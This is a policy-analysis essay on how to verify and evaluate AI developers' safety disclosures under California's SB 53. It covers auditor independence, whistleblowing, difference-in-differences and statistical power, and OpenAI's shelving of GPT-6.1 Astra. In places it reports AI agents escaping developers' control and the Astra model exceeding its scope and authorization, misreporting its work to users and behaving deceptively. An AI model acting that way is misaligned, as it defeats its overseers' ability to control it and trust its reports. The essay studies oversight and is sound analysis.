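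Ballou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality*, studied how often companies corrected figures in earlier sustainability reports. Companies that bought assurance did so more often, which suggests that the checkers were finding mistakes. This is encouraging, but companies choose whether to buy assurance, and those that do may be more careful anyway. A corrected figure also doesn't mean that the company changed its conduct.

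The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for accuracy.

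Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. The reformed auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and their plants cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. It shows that an audit requirement can be nearly useless when the audited company picks the auditor, and that honest audits can change what companies do.

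The danger from a model is far harder to measure than particulates, so an AI auditor would often have to use judgment where Gujarat's auditors could take a reading. That makes the auditor's independence more important, because a second auditor can't easily expose a biased judgment.

### Evaluators with real access

AI developers face much less checking than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) argues that outsiders scrutinize AI systems less rigorously than consumer products or corporate accounts. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, and ARI points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

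In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues describe the law more favorably, as one that gives the government the power to verify companies' claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). To make it work, they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, and to decide early how detailed safety frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

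The law's first year fits ARI's description better. A nonprofit and a journalist drew attention to OpenAI's missing tiers, and the state had to investigate to learn how often the company had lost control of its agents. But auditors can't verify a promise to test "as appropriate", so the Carnegie group is right to start with the detail in the frameworks.

California's SB 813, which became law on September 9, 2026, sets standards for "independent verification organizations" (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state is to certify these organizations by 2028. According to the California Assembly, their audits would test whether a model complies with state law or meets an advanced safety standard. A developer with a modest safety plan could pass the first kind of audit, for compliance with SB 53, just by following its plan.

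Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that a second new law creates a registry of evaluators, and that Governor Newsom asked a group of experts whether evaluators should work inside the leading companies. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an early example of the costs. According to Stan, it used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI can easily afford that, but a nonprofit could not spend it often. OpenAI had also invited METR in, and an evaluator that hopes for another invitation has an incentive to soften its criticism. The payment doesn't prove that METR was lenient, and METR published a detailed report. A state could remove that incentive by adopting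 the Gujarat method, in which developers pay into a fund and an official assigns the evaluators.

Secrecy is a harder problem because evaluators need to see unreleased models, internal logs and unfixed weaknesses, and each additional person with access makes a leak or theft more likely. Evaluators could work on the developer's own computers, publish their conclusions and give the sensitive details only to the regulator. Readers would then have to trust them without seeing the evidence. To make that trust reasonable, evaluators should be free to publish what they asked for and what the developer refused to show them.

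### Staff who contradict a report

Employees can see things that a company never shows an auditor. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, they claimed that the company had responded by firing them, forcing them out or significantly changing their duties.

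SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who found that a colleague had deleted test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments removed contractors from SB 53's protections, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, although developers often use contractors to test models. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

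The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken SB 53 or created a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Someone who can show that a published report is false about catastrophic risk should qualify, because the false statement breaks the law. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues who can act on them. According to the California Legislature, it also exempts employees' reports from public records requests. The exemption helps protect employees' identities, but it also means investors and customers may never learn that an employee contradicted the company.

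In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't explain what the three had done.

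The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. They fear that how OpenAI has communicated about the dismissals will discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

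Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and which policy OpenAI applied. A developer needs rules about confidential information, particularly if it gives evaluators access. But even if OpenAI acted properly, researchers now have a reason to say less when evaluators question them.

SB 53 might not help that researcher, because its list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators. A legislature could add certified evaluators to the list. It could also require the developer and the evaluator to agree in writing, before an investigation starts, on what staff may share. An employee who kept to that agreement could then answer questions without risking dismissal, and a company with a genuine complaint about a leak could point to the term the employee had broken.

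## Measuring whether a mandate changed conduct

Outside evaluators and employees can help show whether a developer's report is true. But a developer can report truthfully on things it would have done anyway, so accurate reports don't prove that a disclosure rule changed conduct. Researchers also have to measure what developers do and estimate what they would have done without the rule.

### Outcomes that aren't text

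Safety frameworks are easy to collect, but they are a poor substitute for records of conduct because even a perfect record of their wording wouldn't show whether anyone ran a test. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks with the developers' accounts of what they had changed. Developers did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were more likely to leave those out. A language model did most of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, anyone who relied on developers' announcements would get too favorable a picture.

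Five outcomes come closer to conduct:

| Outcome | Who holds the data | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Days of outside testing before release | The developer and its testers | Allow a long testing period but give little access |
| Share of staff or computing power spent on safety | The developer; job advertisements give outsiders a rough check on staff | Relabel existing work as safety work |
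| Time taken to fix a reported flaw | The developer and whoever reported the flaw | Mark the flaw as fixed after a partial repair |
| Releases delayed or cancelled over safety | The developer; journalists hear about some | Blame safety for a delay that had a commercial cause |
| Incidents per million agent sessions | The developer; victims know about some | Monitor less, or count one long session as several |

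Testing days and repair times are the most useful of these measures because someone outside the company also has a record of them. A researcher can ask the testers when they got access, or retest the reported flaw.

The share of computing power that a developer reports spending on safety depends heavily on what it counts as safety. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Suppose a developer uses 5 of its 100 units of computing power for safety research, then adds 20 units for monitoring. It could report a safety share of 21% (25/120) or 4% (5/120), depending on whether it counts the monitoring.

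The number of cancelled releases can rise either because a developer has become more cautious or because its models have become worse.

Regulators could collect much of this data in confidence. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of models they run internally. The list is for private reports under laws such as SB 53 as well as for public documents.

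### How difference-in-differences works

If outside testing gets longer after a rule takes effect, the rule may not be the reason, because testing may have been getting longer everywhere. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change among similar developers outside the rule. Here are some invented averages, in days of outside testing per release:

| Group | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
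|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 22 | 34 | +12 |
| Uncovered developers | 18 | 24 | +6 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Testing by uncovered developers rose by 6 days, so assume that testing by covered developers would also have risen by 6 without the rule.
2. Covered developers would then have reached 22 + 6 = 28 days.
3. They actually reached 34, so the estimated effect is 34 − 28 = 6 days.

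The method assumes that without the rule the two groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022), a review of the method, adds two more assumptions. The rule must have no effect before it starts, and it must not affect developers it doesn't cover.

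The estimated effect of the rule also depends on whether changes in testing time are compared in days or as percentages. Uncovered developers' testing rose by 6 days, or a third. If covered developers' testing would also have risen by a third without the rule, it would have reached 29.3 days, and the rule added only 4.7 days.

Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. This check is worth doing, but it can't prove that the trends would have stayed similar without the rule. Roth and colleagues repeat an example about height. Boys and girls grow at similar rates until about 13 and then diverge, so a study that relied on this check could wrongly conclude that bar mitzvahs make boys taller. The check can also miss a real difference in trends when the data are noisy. In a simple case they describe, if the check would catch a steady difference only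 half the time, that difference would also make the rule falsely appear to have an effect half the time.

### Why AI developers may not move alike

Covered developers can start preparing long before a rule begins. Anthropic published its SB 53 framework before the law took effect, and European companies seem to have acted before their first sustainability reports were due. In the invented example, suppose 4 of the covered developers' initial 22 days came from preparing early for the rule. Without the rule, they would have started at 18 days and risen to 24, so the true effect is 10 days, but the method's estimate is only 6.

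Shocks such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also bias the estimate unless they add the same number of days of testing to both groups. SB 53's main duties apply only to the largest developers, which journalists and prosecutors also watch most closely. If the attack led these companies to add 8 days of testing and smaller developers to add 2, the rule's estimated effect would be 6 days even if it had done nothing.

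Developers also react to one another. Anthropic searched its own test records because OpenAI had disclosed an intrusion. If developers outside the mandate copy what covered developers do, both groups improve and the mandate's estimated effect shrinks toward zero.

Finally, the Californian, European and New York laws came at almost the same time. OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework covers both California's law and the EU code of practice. If OpenAI tests more because of that framework, comparing covered and uncovered developers cannot show how much of the increase is due to California's law and how much to the EU code. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI has also supported frontier safety laws in New York and Illinois and endorsed four more California bills, so the overlap will probably grow.

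### What sixteen developers can show

Even if every assumption held, there are very few developers to compare. Zhu found only twelve that had published a safety framework. Suppose, generously, that a researcher has eight covered developers and eight uncovered ones. They average 20 days of outside testing before the rule, and the changes at individual developers have a standard deviation of 10 days. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically throws off the estimate, is:

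10 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 10 × √(2/8) = 5 days

By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 9.8 days. For the study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant result, the true effect must be larger still:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 5 = 14 days

Correcting for the small sample raises this to about 15. The study would therefore reliably detect an effect only if the rule increased outside testing by at least 70%.

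Real disclosure rules have seldom had effects that large. The better studies of emissions reporting and mine safety found improvements of roughly 8% to 13%. An increase of 13% here would be 2.6 days, and a researcher would need about 230 developers in each group to detect it reliably.

With sixteen developers, a null result would provide little information about the rule's effect. If the estimated effect were 3 more days of outside testing, the 95% confidence interval would run from 6.8 fewer days to 12.8 more. A legislator could reasonably conclude that the rule probably hadn't doubled outside testing, but not that it had failed. Even if the rule truly added 5 days, or a quarter more testing, the result would be statistically significant only about 17% of the time.

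A positive result could also mislead. Only estimates of at least 9.8 days are statistically significant, so if the true gain is 5 days, any significant estimate will be nearly double that or more.

The standard formula may also be unreliable with so few developers, as Roth and colleagues warn. One alternative is a permutation test, in which a researcher reshuffles which eight of the sixteen developers count as covered and checks how often the shuffled data produce an effect as large as the real one. There are 12,870 ways to choose the eight. The test gives a more trustworthy error rate, but it doesn't make small effects easier to find.

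### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

There are so few developers that researchers may want to study individual decisions. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle more complex tasks without human help. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The model also fell short in how it described its work to users. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

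OpenAI clearly changed its conduct, since it gave up a planned launch. The cause is much harder to establish:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Internal standards | Jain's explanation | OpenAI sets these standards, so something else may have made it apply them strictly |
| Public incidents | The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach had drawn heavy criticism | No report shows that this model was involved in them |
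| Lawsuits | Florida had sued in June | Eight other states and California sued only after the cancellation |
| Political pressure | AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day | The timing may be a coincidence |
| Disclosure law | SB 53 would have required a risk report at release | OpenAI had released other models under the same law |
| Commercial reasons | Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work | Jain also cited safety |

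These causes may have worked together, with an incident leading to a stricter internal standard that a later model then failed. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face attack among the reasons for new safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also paused its largest planned training run using reinforcement learning while it strengthened safeguards. By September 9, Lehane wrote, OpenAI had introduced a mandatory alignment test before wider internal use of Astra.

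Other pressures were building at the same time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes resignations, public warnings from former researchers, and a shortage of computing power that led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

On the public evidence, the test results and the August changes explain the decision best. SB 53 had been in force for almost nine months, so the law alone can't explain why OpenAI cancelled this model after releasing others. But it may have made a bad release riskier by requiring OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessments, though nobody outside the company can tell whether that affected the decision.

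The case is also hard to classify. Most outlets called it a cancellation, but Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay. OpenAI had launched three other models in September, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Cancelling a public release also doesn't prove that the company stopped using the model internally. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both in internal use and in public release, but stressed an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users.

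A count of delayed releases would also include delays that the mandate didn't cause. For example, in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

### Designing a rule so that researchers can test it

A legislature can make a rule much easier to evaluate by planning the evaluation before the rule starts. The easiest step is to require developers to hand over several years of earlier records. Averaging over more releases reduces noise. If this halved the standard deviation to 5 days, the study could reliably find an effect of 7 days instead of 14. The records should also start before the law passed, so that early preparation doesn't distort the baseline. Methods for rules that start at different times can allow for such preparation only if the researcher knows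 how early it began, according to *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (2025).

Records from before the rule also let researchers test how fragile a result is. Suppose the estimated effect is 6 days, and the two groups' yearly changes differed by at most 3 days before the rule. If the groups would have diverged by no more than 3 days afterwards without the rule, the true effect is between 3 and 9 days, leaving chance aside. If they could have diverged by up to 6 days, the true effect is between 0 and 12 days, so the rule may have had no effect. Roth and colleagues recommend reporting how much divergence would be enough to make the result inconclusive. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) extends the approach to cases where companies also prepare before the rule takes effect.

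A mandate's effect would be easier to measure if different developers came under it at different times. New York's later start date doesn't achieve this, because many developers its law covers were already under California's. A legislature could instead draw lots, so that half the developers start reporting in 2028 and the rest in 2029. Drawing lots would make the two groups comparable on average, though with sixteen developers they could still differ by chance.

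Researchers would have to choose their comparisons carefully. Suppose the rule adds 6 days of testing in a developer's first year under it and another 6 in the second, and nothing else changes. In 2028 the early group gains 6 days and the late group gains none, so the estimated effect is 6 days, which is correct. In 2029 both groups gain 6 days, so using the early group as the comparison would wrongly suggest that the rule had no effect on the late group.

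Researchers could also compare developers just above and just below a size threshold. A developer with $490 million in revenue probably resembles one with $510 million, but only the second has SB 53's main duties. However, very few developers are likely to be that close to the threshold at once, and one just below it could postpone a sale to stay there. The computing thresholds may be more useful for separating the effects of the EU and California laws, because a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's threshold for a frontier model.

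Internal documents can provide evidence about motives that no comparison of averages can. The lawsuits against OpenAI may bring out emails, meeting minutes and draft reports. If staff wrote a release standard for GPT-6.1 Astra before they saw the test results, that would support Jain's explanation. A message from a manager worried about what SB 53 would make the company publish would be evidence that the law changed its conduct. This evidence is incomplete, since legal advice is usually privileged and only companies that are sued have to produce such documents. Managers who expect a lawsuit may also write with a judge in mind.

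Researchers should publish their analysis plan before they see the results. If a rule has no effect and they test five independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, they have a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result (1 − 0.95^5). The plan should specify one main outcome, the comparison group, the starting date and the smallest effect that would justify the rule's cost. It should also specify how to count a release like GPT-6.1 Astra.
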